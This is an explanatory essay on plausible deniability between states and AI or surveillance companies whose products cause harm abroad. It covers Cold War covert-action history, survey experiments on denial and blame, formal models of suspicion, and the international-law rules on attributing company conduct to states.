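# Plausible Deniability Between States and AI Companies, and Who Answers for Harm Abroad

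## What it means for a state to deny a company

Plausible deniability is the ability of a state or a leader to disclaim an act or a relationship because the available evidence is inconclusive. The idea comes from espionage, but it also applies when an artificial intelligence (AI) company sells a system abroad and people come to harm. The company's government may say that the company is private, and the company may say that the customer decided how to use the product.

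Something close to this happened in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. MizarVision, a firm in Hangzhou, uses AI to identify aircraft, ships and missile defences in satellite images and other open data. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that, before the fighting started, images credited to the firm gave the number and type of aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. On 27 March the United States lost an E-3 Sentry radar plane at that base. American officials disagree about whether adversaries make real use of such tools, but in May the State Department sanctioned MizarVision and two Chinese satellite firms. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "maliciously linking and smearing", according to The Star's *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran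 wears sanctions with pride* (2026). Newsgd's *Does a Chinese company disclose U.S. military information?*, a Chinese fact-checking article, described MizarVision as a private company and the allegation as baseless. MizarVision did not answer reporters. Emposat, a Chinese satellite-control company that the Financial Times had linked to a deal with Iran, said it knew of no military users of its services, according to China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*.

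The home state is the government with power over the company, here China. The host country is the country where the customer uses the product or where the harm occurs.

### Origins in American covert action

In December 1947 the US National Security Council, worried about Soviet psychological warfare, authorised the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to run its own psychological operations in peacetime. According to the Office of the Historian's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, the CIA got the job partly because it controlled "unvouchered" funds, which it could spend with little risk of exposure in Washington. On 18 June 1948 the Council issued directive NSC 10/2, which widened the task to include propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and help for underground resistance movements. Officials had to plan each operation so that outsiders would see no American responsibility for it and so that,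 if it came to light, "the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility". The directive excluded armed conflict by recognised military forces.

At this stage denial protected the country, and by the 1970s it also protected the country's leaders. The Church Committee, led by Senator Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies and published *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) despite intense pressure from President Ford's White House to withhold it, according to the National Security Archive. In the chapter *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, the senators concluded that officials had stretched "plausible denial" so far that it masked the decisions of the president and senior staff.

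According to the senators, subordinates did not fully inform their superiors, so that the superiors could later deny knowledge. The interdepartmental groups that reviewed operations served as "circuit breakers" that kept discussion of them out of the Oval Office. Officials spoke in euphemisms, and the senators saw a danger that a president might order something by a hint, or might miss a hint and never learn what the CIA was doing. In one plot to kill Fidel Castro, CIA officers worked through underworld figures and decided not to tell the review group.

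Congress had already made it harder for presidents to deny knowing about covert action. Under the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974, the CIA could spend money on a covert operation only after the president had signed a "finding" that it was important to national security and had informed Congress. But the practice continued. In the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, members of Ronald Reagan's staff secretly sold arms to Iran and used proceeds to support Nicaraguan rebels. The national security adviser, John Poindexter, testified that he had deliberately not asked the president, so that Reagan could deny it.

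Scholars of covert action have drawn two models from this history. In the state model, a government disclaims an operation to other governments, mostly for international reasons, such as fear of retaliation or of being caught breaking the rule against intervention. Many people can expose the operation, including captured agents, foreign intelligence services and reporters. This model is fairly compatible with democracy, because elected officials at home may know of the operation and approve it. In the executive model, a leader disclaims knowledge of an operation to citizens and the legislature for domestic reasons, and only a few insiders can say what the leader knew. This conflicts directly with democracy, because voters cannot judge a decision that nobody admits to having made.

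Both models also apply to companies. A foreign ministry uses the state model when it tells other governments that an exporter is private. A minister uses the executive model when telling parliament that officials approved a controversial sale without the minister's knowledge. In that case, the minister does not need to claim that the company is independent.

### Denials that few people believed

In *Grey is the new black*, the intelligence scholars Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich (2018) argue that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday". American newspapers wrote about the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. In the 1980s Reagan hinted openly that the United States was arming the Afghan resistance, and senators toured the border to see the war. Some of the Cold War's "secret armies" had as many as 40,000 people.

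The mistake, in their account, was to confuse whether a sponsor's role is apparent with whether the sponsor acknowledges it. A role can be apparent for years without any acknowledgement. A state practices implausible deniability when it refuses to acknowledge a role that most observers already believe it has.

By 1964, when British officials were running "secret" wars in Yemen and Indonesia, they distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. They called an operation untraceable if nobody would suspect British involvement or, at worst, nobody could prove it. They called it deniable if there was arguable evidence of official involvement but the government still thought it politically feasible to deny complicity in the House of Commons or at the United Nations.

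Cormac and Aldrich would therefore drop plausibility from the definition and speak of "unacknowledged activity" or, in their conclusion, "non-acknowledged intervention". President Nasser of Egypt, for example, knew enough about the British operation in Yemen to send the men running it a Christmas card. Cormac and Aldrich see good reasons for a state to keep silent even after everyone knows. A visible but unadmitted operation can show an adversary that the sponsor is determined, while leaving both sides room to avoid open war.

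Not claiming responsibility also makes it harder for opponents to respond when they have to persuade others. After the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities, both Riyadh and Washington saw an Iranian campaign. But without conclusive evidence or a claim of responsibility, a tough military response would have looked illegitimate and put allied support at risk. IGCC's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* attributes this observation to the political scientist Austin Carson. Researchers have used surveys to test whether denial also lowers blame among ordinary citizens.

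Cormac and Aldrich concede that the historical argument has a selection problem. Operations that stayed secret are missing from the record, so the known cases lean towards those that leaked and towards paramilitary campaigns too large to hide. Nobody can say what share of all denials were implausible, but the narrower claim, that a denial can remain useful after people stop believing it, does not depend on that share. They also warn that where states habitually take unacknowledged action, rumour spreads beyond the sponsor's control and people begin to suspect secret state involvement everywhere. Foreign buyers may then suspect even a company that really is independent.

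### Denying an act and denying a relationship

Cold War denials were mostly about acts, but a government whose companies sell abroad more often needs to deny its relationship with a company. The act itself may be public. MizarVision, for example, claims on its own website to have "exposed" the refuelling patterns of American carrier groups, and the dispute is over whom the company serves. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a state can benefit from private innovation and still disclaim the actions of "ostensibly private companies".

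For a company selling into a distrustful market, a state's denial of any relationship with it is more valuable than a denial of a particular act, because it covers every sale, including future ones. It also addresses wary buyers' main concern, since a city that would never let a foreign government run its cameras might let a foreign company do so. Companies therefore make this denial themselves, often when no particular harm is at issue. When the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of firms with links to the Chinese military in June 2026, Baidu called the suggestion that it is a military company "totally baseless", as OPB's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026) reported. The Chinese camera maker Dahua describes itself as a "publicly traded corporation", according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Dahua's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*. Even if accurate,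 that description does little to show that Dahua is independent of the state, because a listed company can have state-owned shareholders, and Dahua does.

This is also why such denials are hard to refute. A single order or payment record may disprove "we did not do it", but whether a company is "not ours" depends on which tie the speaker means and how much of it amounts to control. A home state's public defense of a company does not prove control either. China's foreign ministry promised to "firmly safeguard" the rights of Chinese companies after the MizarVision sanctions, but governments commonly speak up for exporters they do not control.

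Sometimes neither the state nor the company issues a denial. Journalists at Forbidden Stories, an investigative network, obtained contracts for FindFace, a facial recognition program made by the Russian company NtechLab. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) reported that NtechLab authorised an Iranian start-up to work with the program in 2019 and that front companies helped to hide its purchase by Iran's security agencies. The buyer had as much reason to hide the deal as the seller. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, assumes that the authorities used FindFace in the crackdown of January 2026, when early estimates put the death toll above 30,000, though no one could verify this on the ground. None of the organisations the journalists named replied to them, and NtechLab does not mention Iran on its website.

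### Four links between a government and a company

A government can hold power over a company through ownership and finance, legal compulsion, contracts, and export licences. Some of these ties are easier for outsiders to see than others, which affects the kind of denial a government can make.

**Ownership and finance** covers shares, subsidies and loans. Dahua has received Chinese government subsidies, and NtechLab has ties to Rostec, the holding company at the centre of Russia's arms industry. The Chinese government has put hundreds of millions of dollars into private firms whose AI has military uses. This is usually the easiest of the four links to trace, at least for publicly listed companies. But a subsidy open to a whole industry is weak evidence that the state controls any one firm.

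**Legal compulsion** applies even to companies in which the state owns no stake, so a change of shareholders does not remove it. Founders, researchers and executives of Chinese AI start-ups must now seek official permission to travel abroad, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). A company may truthfully say that it has never received an improper order, yet it cannot show that it would be free to refuse one.

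**Contracts** give a government the influence of a large customer. Dahua has won lucrative contracts with the authorities in the Uyghur region, where it supplies and directly operates surveillance systems. The evidence is thinner for MizarVision, which holds a certificate that suppliers to the Chinese military need, but this does not show that it has sold the military anything. A government can also influence a company it does not own simply by making a request. China in Space noted that the American imagery companies Planet Labs and Vantor stopped publishing pictures of the region during the Iran war because their government asked them to.

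A company needs an export licence before it sells a controlled product to a foreign buyer. In June 2026, China used its power over exports to bar sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, to American defence firms. A government that can block a sale takes some part in every sale it allows. If it has examined the buyer and the stated purpose, it can hardly claim ignorance of the deal, though it can still say that the buyer later broke the terms.

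All four describe what a government could do to a company, not what it has done. A company's apparent independence from a government may be something the state arranged, something it tolerates because it is convenient, or real. Fedasiuk draws a similar line between companies that act at a state's direction and those that are strongly aligned with it. MizarVision shows how hard it is to tell from outside. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that Chinese intelligence is under pressure and has such firms advertise how much they can see, in which case the state arranged the publicity. But a start-up hoping for military contracts might publish the same images unprompted, and Beijing would only have to tolerate it. The public evidence fits either account. The answer can also change after a sale, because a company that was independent when it signed the contract may later face a new law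 or shareholder.

### Three kinds of accountability

The effect of a denial depends on who has to accept it. Judges in the home state, the host country or an international court decide legal liability, and they require proof. To hold the state responsible, they must find that the conduct counts as the state's own, which is called legal attribution, and the tests of control for that are demanding. To hold the company liable, they need evidence of what it did or knew. Someone whom FindFace identified in a crowd in Tehran would face a chain running from a Russian developer through an Iranian licensee and a front company to a security agency, and each could blame the next.

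Political blame comes from voters, legislators and other governments, who can act on what they believe without proof. The US House Select Committee on China attributed MizarVision's work to companies "tied to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, although there was no public proof that the party had directed it. A government that needs its allies to join in a response may need stronger evidence, as the aftermath of the 2019 Saudi attacks showed.

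Customers, banks and investors decide whether a company loses its market. They can act without proof, since a cautious purchasing office can choose another supplier, and a failed denial of a relationship hurts a company most directly through this lost business. Governments can also force the loss through sanctions. The American listing froze any assets MizarVision had under US jurisdiction and barred Americans from dealing with it, which in effect cut it off from the US-led financial system, as The Star explained. But China in Space expected little practical effect, because Chinese rules from 2021 may allow firms in China to ignore such measures, and MizarVision went on communicating in public as though nothing had happened. NtechLab has been under European Union sanctions since 2023 and on an American blacklist since December 2024. It says it has sold its products to 400 major customers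 in 34 countries.

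## Whether denial reduces blame: experiments and models

Historical cases are a poor guide to what a denial achieves, because governments tend to deny when they expect it to work, and nobody can rerun a crisis with an admission instead. Survey experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to read versions of an invented story that differ in one detail. Differences between the groups' answers, beyond those due to chance, come from that detail.

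### Denying an attack despite the evidence

In three such experiments, samples representative of the American public read a short news report, labelled as fictional, about an attack on American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Two tankers sank, and independent observers said the attacking ships looked like Iranian naval vessels. Iran's foreign minister claimed responsibility in one version of the report and denied any involvement in the other. Respondents rated four possible responses (public condemnation, economic sanctions, airstrikes, and war with an invasion), and the researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

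The first experiment, with 954 people in September 2022, found that the denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points. Support for an airstrike fell by 22 percent and support for war by 19 percent. The second experiment, with 477 people in the same month, replaced Iran with Qatar, which is on better terms with Washington. The effect was about 50 percent larger.

In the third experiment, with 492 people in July 2023, the researchers made the case against Iran as strong as they could. Sailors on several ships identified the attackers, the US government released satellite images, and foreign intelligence services and reporters supplied evidence that Iran's leaders had given the order. The effect of the denial shrank to less than a quarter of its size in the first experiment and did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Of the four responses, analyzed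 separately, only support for condemnation and sanctions fell significantly. Cormac and Aldrich argued from history that a denial can stay useful after people stop believing it. The third experiment suggests that it does, but that it loses much of its value as the evidence builds up.

The researchers also asked respondents how certain they were that the accused country was responsible, how insulted they felt, and how much America's reputation would suffer if it did nothing. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate belief or feeling. In the first experiment, lower certainty accounted for 32 percent of the effect, less worry about reputation for 22 percent and a weaker sense of insult for 10 percent. For Qatar, certainty accounted for 60 percent. Doubt therefore appears to matter most, but a denial can also calm people who don't believe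 it, because an open claim of responsibility challenges the target country to respond and makes it lose face if it doesn't.

All of these figures compare a denial with a confession. The experiments did not include silence, ambiguous statements or partial denials, which the researchers expected to calm the public less. A government facing questions about one of its companies will rarely consider confessing, so its gain from denying involvement rather than saying nothing is probably smaller than 14 points.

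In an earlier American experiment, whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility for an explosion made no significant difference to support for an airstrike or a war against it. Respondents read that Russia had warned NATO of unpredictable consequences if it kept arming Ukraine, that an explosion had then hit a NATO base in Poland that handled the weapons, and that intelligence agencies and independent analysts had named Russia as the likely culprit. One possible reason for the result is that few people want to attack a nuclear power even if it claims responsibility, so a denial has little support to reduce.

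A general reason to distrust evidence also makes denials more believable. In an experiment on the deniability of electronic messages, participants were much more likely to believe a denial if they had access to a tool for forging screenshots, or had only heard that one existed. An expert cryptographer's assertion that there was no evidence also made them more likely to believe it, but the effect was smaller. This matters for cases such as the leaked FindFace contracts, where the public record consists largely of documents that a company could call fake.

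### Attacking through a proxy

A proxy is a non-state person, group or company that acts for a state, however close or distant their ties. Experiments on proxies vary who carries out the attack, and the sponsoring state need not say anything.

In experiments on three surveys, published in 2023, Scott Williamson tested how people respond to attacks by proxies of China, Russia and Iran. According to Sukin and Hedgecock's summary in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026), people blamed a state less when it used a proxy, but they wanted forceful retaliation against the proxy at least as much as against the state.

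Lauren Sukin and Kathryn Hedgecock ran an experiment with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets read about a small American force in Somalia that trains local units to fight piracy and terrorism. An attacker crosses the Somali border and strikes in a coastal city, leaving four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians as casualties. The scenario had six versions. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and the attack was either armed or a cyberattack. Each cadet then chose one response: a denunciation, no action, or an armed operation, a cyber operation or sanctions against either the state or the insurgents.

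Acting through a sponsored group most clearly affected whom the cadets wanted to hit. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent chose an armed strike on Iran. When the Iranian-sponsored group attacked, only 7 percent did, although 71 percent of the cadets who read that version thought the group had strong ties to Iran. When the story named no sponsor, 72 percent wanted to retaliate against the insurgents and 8 percent against the state they suspected. After adjusting for the cadets' backgrounds and views, Sukin and Hedgecock estimate that using a sponsored group cut the chance of an armed or cyber military response against the state by about 32 percentage points.

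The cadets' written explanations suggest that they spared Iran mainly because striking it was dangerous, not because they doubted its role. Most wrote about proportion, deterring the next attack and avoiding a larger war. One objected that Iran's backing was known but "we cannot necessarily prove this", but few worried about how a strike would look to others. Real governments sometimes behave similarly. Sukin and Hedgecock cite work by Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, who found that states choose face-saving, calming responses to cyberattacks even when they are highly confident about who carried them out.

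The paper's other main finding, that deniable attacks make escalation more likely, needs more careful interpretation. The researchers counted a response as escalation if it was a less deniable kind of action than the attack, such as answering a cyberattack with armed force, or answering a proxy's attack by striking its sponsor. By this measure, 27.5 percent of cadets escalated after attacks by insurgents and 13.5 percent after attacks by the Iranian army. The gap between cyberattacks (40.7 percent) and armed attacks (5.0 percent) was wider.

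Part of the difference comes from how escalation was measured. After an armed attack by the Iranian army, nothing on the list could count as escalation, because the cadets already faced open force from a state. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and compare the answers with what random choice would produce. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54 percent escalated, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent did, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. The cadets were clearly not choosing at random, but they escalated less often than chance after the group's armed attack, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that using a proxy provokes escalation.

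The experiments conflict less than they seem to. The tanker experiments measured how much force people wanted to use against the accused state, and a denial reduced it. Sukin and Hedgecock's escalation measure instead compares the response with the attack that provoked it, so a strike on Iran counts as escalation after a proxy's attack but as a proportional reply after an attack by Iran itself. Their figures on strikes against Iran agree with the tanker results. Williamson's finding does too, since the cadets were quite willing to use force as long as it was against the insurgents. Blame, the wish to retaliate and the intensity of retaliation can change independently, so a sponsor may get less blame and face a milder response while the public remains as eager as before to punish someone.

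People also assume a sponsor when the story names none. Of the 245 cadets who read about an insurgent group with no named backer, only 104 thought that no state supported it. Another 44 named Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia. The story hinted at foreign involvement, since the group had crossed a border, but it gave no evidence against any particular country. The sample is also skewed, because cadets are more hawkish than civilians and more likely to be male and Republican.

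### Why victims are surer than bystanders

After attacks on tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, the United States blamed Iran, while Japan and Germany said the evidence was insufficient. Both are close US allies, and Washington made considerable efforts to persuade them, so the common explanation for such splits, that the target has secret intelligence it cannot share, seems less likely here. *Can you have it both ways* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) proposes that targets and third parties can reach different conclusions from the same information because targets are angrier. Earlier psychological research found that anger makes people feel certain and look for someone to blame. Angry people also examine evidence less carefully and dismiss what does not fit.

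To test this, they showed 402 American adults a report of a terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties, along with a photograph of a wrecked building. The attack had struck either "your country" or "a foreign country". Intelligence agencies and the media suspected a fictional group called the Sons of Freedom, which had either claimed the attack or stayed silent. When the group stayed silent, 51 percent of those who read that their own country was attacked were at least somewhat confident that the group was responsible, compared with 34 percent of those who read about a foreign country. When the group claimed the attack, the two sets of readers did not differ significantly.

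Across both the claimed and unclaimed versions, 33 percent of people in the target country picked anger as their main feeling, compared with 20 percent of the others. Confusion was the main feeling for 12 percent of people in the target country and 27 percent of the others. The researchers' mediation analysis indicates that anger explains part of the gap in confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Respondents named a culprit before they reported their feelings, so being sure of the culprit may have made some of them angry. Pischedda and colleagues also could not run the usual check for whether some unmeasured factor was responsible, because the method does not work with their yes-or-no measures of anger and attribution.

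A government also does not always act when it is confident about who attacked it. After the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in 2000, American officials suspected al-Qaeda, but Presidents Clinton and Bush both decided not to retaliate because they lacked firm proof. Although the United States was the victim, it held itself to a standard of proof closer to a bystander's.

### Two models of suspicion

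The experiments take the attack as given. Researchers use formal models to study when a government would choose a deniable method in the first place, knowing that others will try to work out what it did.

Using a proxy has costs. The sponsor cannot fully control it, and it may bungle the job or go further than the sponsor wanted. In a model that Justin Canfil published in 2022, whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how much evidence victims require before they accuse the sponsor. A simplified version of the trade-off shows why. Let *d* be the chance that the victim blames the state if it acts directly, and *p* the chance if it uses a proxy. Let *B* be the damage that blame does and *K* the extra cost of working through someone else. The proxy is worth using only if

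(*d* − *p*) × *B* > *K*.

If victims insist on direct proof, such as an intercepted order, *p* is low and using a proxy is worthwhile. If they will accuse on circumstantial evidence, such as motive and past ties, *p* rises towards *d*. The benefit on the left then shrinks towards zero while the cost on the right stays the same, so the state does better to act directly or not at all.

A state that everyone blames may still want to use proxies, partly because no one can easily hold it to account in law for what they do. International law has few rules for non-state actors and limited means of enforcement, which Chatham House (2026) names as one of the attractions of cyber proxies for Russia.

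Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, criticise earlier models, including Canfil's, for assuming that a government suffers consequences when its covert action is exposed but not when people merely infer it. In their own model, the audience knows what the government wants and, when the government gets it, wonders how.

The model has a leader and an audience. The leader is either scrupulous, and never uses covert action, or unscrupulous, and will use it if it seems worthwhile. The audience doesn't know which, but initially thinks the leader is probably scrupulous. The leader learns privately whether an available public measure, such as sanctions, would be effective, and then chooses the public measure, covert action, both or neither. The policy succeeds or fails, partly by luck. If the leader used covert action, direct evidence of it may come out, and Joseph and Malis call the probability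 of this the level of transparency. The audience sees whether the leader took the public measure, the outcome and any direct evidence. It then rewards the leader if it still thinks the leader is probably scrupulous, and otherwise punishes the leader.

The difficult case for the leader is a success with no visible cause. Suppose the leader took no public measure, the policy succeeded anyway, and no evidence of covert action emerged. By Bayes' rule, the audience's belief that the leader is scrupulous becomes

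*sL* / (*sL* + (1 − *s*) × [(1 − *c*)*L* + *c*(1 − *t*)*E*]),

where *s* is the audience's initial belief, *L* the chance of success by luck, *c* the chance that an unscrupulous leader uses covert action, *t* the level of transparency and *E* the chance that covert action succeeds. Some invented numbers show how this works. Take an initial belief of 60 percent, a 10 percent chance of lucky success, a 60 percent chance that covert action succeeds, and an unscrupulous leader who uses it half the time. If covert action comes to light 80 percent of the time, the absence of evidence is reassuring, and the belief slips only to about 58 percent. If it comes to light 20 percent of the time, the absence of evidence means little. The belief falls to about 34 percent, and the audience punishes the leader without any direct proof.

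In the full model, the leader anticipates this. When transparency is high, covert action is too risky, and the audience attributes an unexplained success to luck. At intermediate levels, an unscrupulous leader sometimes risks acting covertly. When transparency is low, suspicion becomes the greater danger, so the leader sometimes adds a public measure that they privately expect to fail. If the policy then succeeds, the public measure offers an innocent explanation. Joseph and Malis call this a cover story. It works only while the audience is unsure whether the public measure could have succeeded. But the public measure also draws attention and makes the audience more suspicious until the outcome is known.

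Joseph and Malis's main historical case is Guatemala in 1954, where the CIA prepared 480 Guatemalans to overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz, who resigned that June. They argue that some of Washington's public measures against him make sense only as cover, and that observers at the time found the cover convincing. They chose the case because it fits the model's conditions, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

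Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, give a more general definition that suits bureaucratic decisions. Someone who acts on a secret message has plausible deniability if the information they would have had without the message could justify the same action. For example, an official who approves an export licence on a secret instruction has plausible deniability if the ordinary file on the buyer would have supported approval.

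### From attacks to sales

The paper on the tanker experiments suggests that its result may matter in business, but it does not test this. None of the experiments measured a buyer's trust or a victim's access to a court, and there are reasons to expect buyers to react differently.

In the attack stories, acting on a mistaken belief could mean bombing the wrong country, so doubt favours restraint. A buyer who can easily choose another supplier has reason to do so when in doubt, so a denial that leaves officials unsure could prevent an airstrike but still lose a contract. If the suspect product is much cheaper or has no rival, however, the buyer has a motive to accept a weak denial, much as a government that wants to stay out of a conflict has a motive to find the evidence inconclusive.

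The proxy results probably carry over better, because they do not depend on anyone believing the sponsor innocent. Most of the cadets thought Iran had strong ties to the group and still chose to target the group. The American response to MizarVision looks similar, since Washington sanctioned three companies and left the Chinese state alone. But one case is weak evidence, and a government has reasons unrelated to deniability for punishing a foreign company. Sanctioning a firm does it far less harm than confronting a major trading partner.

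Joseph and Malis's model could plausibly apply to commerce too, although they do not propose this. Foreign buyers often know that a government wants its technology companies to expand abroad. If one of those companies wins a contract that its price and quality do not explain, buyers may suspect hidden help. An open export loan or a public trade mission would offer another explanation, and a good product at a fair price would offer a better one. A company could therefore lose trust because its success is hard to explain, even if no one finds a secret payment.

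The anger experiment is harder to apply. People harmed by a foreign-made surveillance system resemble the target in that story, while banks, investors and other governments resemble the third parties. If the pattern holds, the people with the least power over the company would be the most certain of its role. But victims often have a more obvious culprit in their own police, and may direct their anger at the police rather than at the supplier and its home state.

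These findings are limited because the respondents were American. The United States can strike back at almost anyone, and most host countries cannot. The tanker researchers tested whether hawkishness, national chauvinism, or trust in other nations, the news or the government changed the effect of a denial on support for escalation, and found a significant difference in only three of fifteen tests. They take this as a sign that the results would hold in other countries. That is encouraging, but the tests compared Americans with each other, and only a survey in a host country could show how people there react.

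The experiments resemble court cases even less, because courts require proof. The 71 percent of cadets who saw strong ties between Iran and the insurgents did not have to prove what Iran had ordered.

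## When a company's acts count as the state's in international law

A court that hears a claim against a state over harm abroad must decide whether the conduct counts as the state's own and whether it broke an obligation binding that state. A state that denies its link to a company is contesting the first point. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (2007), which decides disputes between states, treated Articles 4, 8 and 16 as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. It left open whether the other rules on attribution have the same status.

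The Commission starts from the position that private conduct does not count as the state's. In theory, a state could be held responsible for the conduct of all its nationals and every company registered in its territory. International law does not go that far, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account, so a company's acts do not count as a state's merely because it is registered there.

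When the customer is a foreign police force, the host country is the easiest state to hold responsible, because the police are part of the state. If Iran's security agencies used FindFace to identify protesters, that was Iran's conduct, regardless of who wrote the software. The company's home state may also be responsible, depending on its relationship with the company and on what its own officials did.

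### Organs, public powers, instructions and adoption

Article 4 covers state organs, including ministries, courts, police forces and the governments of provinces and cities. Anything an organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state, even signing a commercial contract. A government cannot avoid responsibility for a body that acts as its organ by giving that body some other status in domestic law. In the Commission's view, official "guidance" to private firms is also an act of the state, although it may not breach any obligation. A ministry's letter to an AI company is therefore always the state's conduct, but what the company does in response may not be.

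Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. These can include private companies, such as security firms that guard prisons and airlines with delegated powers over immigration, both of which are among the Commission's examples. The state's share of a company's capital does not decide whether it qualifies, and a company can qualify even if it has full discretion in using its powers. The state answers only for what the company does in exercising governmental authority. If a railway company has police powers, for example, the state answers for its policing but not for its ticket sales.

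Dahua operates surveillance systems for the authorities in the Uyghur region, and that work might fall under Article 5 if Chinese law gives the company public powers. Its camera sales to foreign cities look more like ordinary commerce, which Article 5 does not cover. A host country can also give a foreign company such powers. If its law put the company in charge of screening travellers, Article 5 would make the screening the host country's act.

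Most disputes about exporters would depend on Article 8. It treats the conduct of a private person or group as the state's if they were in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that caused the harm.

According to the commentary on Article 8, international law generally treats a company as separate from its owner, even when the owner is a state, unless the corporate form is a mere device for fraud or evasion. Founding or owning a company does not by itself make its conduct the state's. The tribunal that handled American claims against Iran after the 1979 revolution heard a case in which a state-owned oil company had in effect seized a foreign firm's property. It did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its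 ownership to direct it. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to Iran because the government had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result.

A state can therefore give a company directions through its shareholding, but a claimant has to show that it did. The shareholding can still be useful evidence, and tribunals that hear foreign investors' claims often look closely at ownership when they apply Article 8, according to a Lexology chapter on investment arbitration.

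Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct by later adopting it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. After Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue and other Iranian authorities endorsed this, the occupation became an act of the Iranian state.

A state adopts a company's conduct only if it clearly identifies the conduct and accepts it as its own, so approval alone is not enough. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that "patriotic hackers" might have interfered in American elections, a remark Chatham House considers too weak to qualify. China's public support for its companies after the MizarVision sanctions is even further from meeting the test. A state that merely admits past funding, as Russia did with the Wagner Group, a private military company, does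 not adopt any particular abuse.

Article 11 gives governments a legal reason to maintain a denial that few people believe. If a state unequivocally adopts an act as its own, the act is attributed to it, whereas an evasive answer leaves its accuser to prove that the state instructed or controlled the people who acted. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires, and Argentina accused Israel of complicity. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied the charge.

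Courts also hesitate to treat political statements as admissions of legal responsibility. In 2005, the government in Belgrade issued a declaration after a television channel showed paramilitaries murdering six Bosnian Muslim prisoners near Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice saw the declaration as political and not as such an admission, according to its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007).

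### How much control is enough

Two international courts have long disagreed about what "control" means in Article 8, and three judgments about armed groups define the disagreement. The first concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States backed against Nicaragua's left-wing government in the 1980s.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, swore that the CIA had chosen or approved the group's political leaders and general staff. He also said that the CIA ordered the fighters not to destroy farms and crops in 1983, then ordered them to do so in 1984. The court accepted that at one stage the contras could not carry out their most important operations without American support.

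In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice refused to attribute the contras' killings and kidnappings to the United States, because the contras could well have committed them without American control. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the specific operations in which the violations took place. The court did attribute to the United States the attacks on ports and oil installations by a small group of Latin American operatives, whom American agents paid, instructed and supervised.

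The Court also distinguished the ability to control the contras from the use of that ability. A congressional intelligence committee had called the contras an independent force that the United States could control only by threatening to stop aid. The Court accepted that this gave the United States potential control, but lacked evidence of how far it had used it. The contras kept fighting after the authorisation for military aid ended in October 1984, which suggested that they were not completely dependent on that aid. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, so the Court separately examined a manual the CIA had written for the contras, which included advice on how to "neutralize" selected judges and police officials.

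Thirteen years later, judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 1999) rejected this test as too strict. The defendant, Duško Tadić, was a Bosnian Serb. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*, his case arose from the Bosnian Serb takeover of Prijedor and the attack on nearby Kozarac in 1992, after which non-Serb civilians were held in several prison facilities. Some of the charges applied only in an international war, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of neighbouring Yugoslavia.

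The judges reasoned that the rules on attribution exist to stop states from acting through private individuals and then disowning them, and that the degree of control required can vary with the facts. If a state hires someone to kidnap an official or blow up a power station, a claimant must still prove that the state gave specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. For an organised military force, the judges accepted "overall control", which requires the state to take part in planning and supervising the force's military operations as well as financing and equipping it.

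The facts met this test. The Yugoslav army had formally left Bosnia in May 1992, but many of its officers and units stayed behind as the new Bosnian Serb army, and Belgrade kept paying salaries. The tribunal's summary, the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, refers to control over armed forces, militias and paramilitary units. Applying the test to a software company would extend it well beyond the setting for which the judges devised it, even though such a company also has a chain of command.

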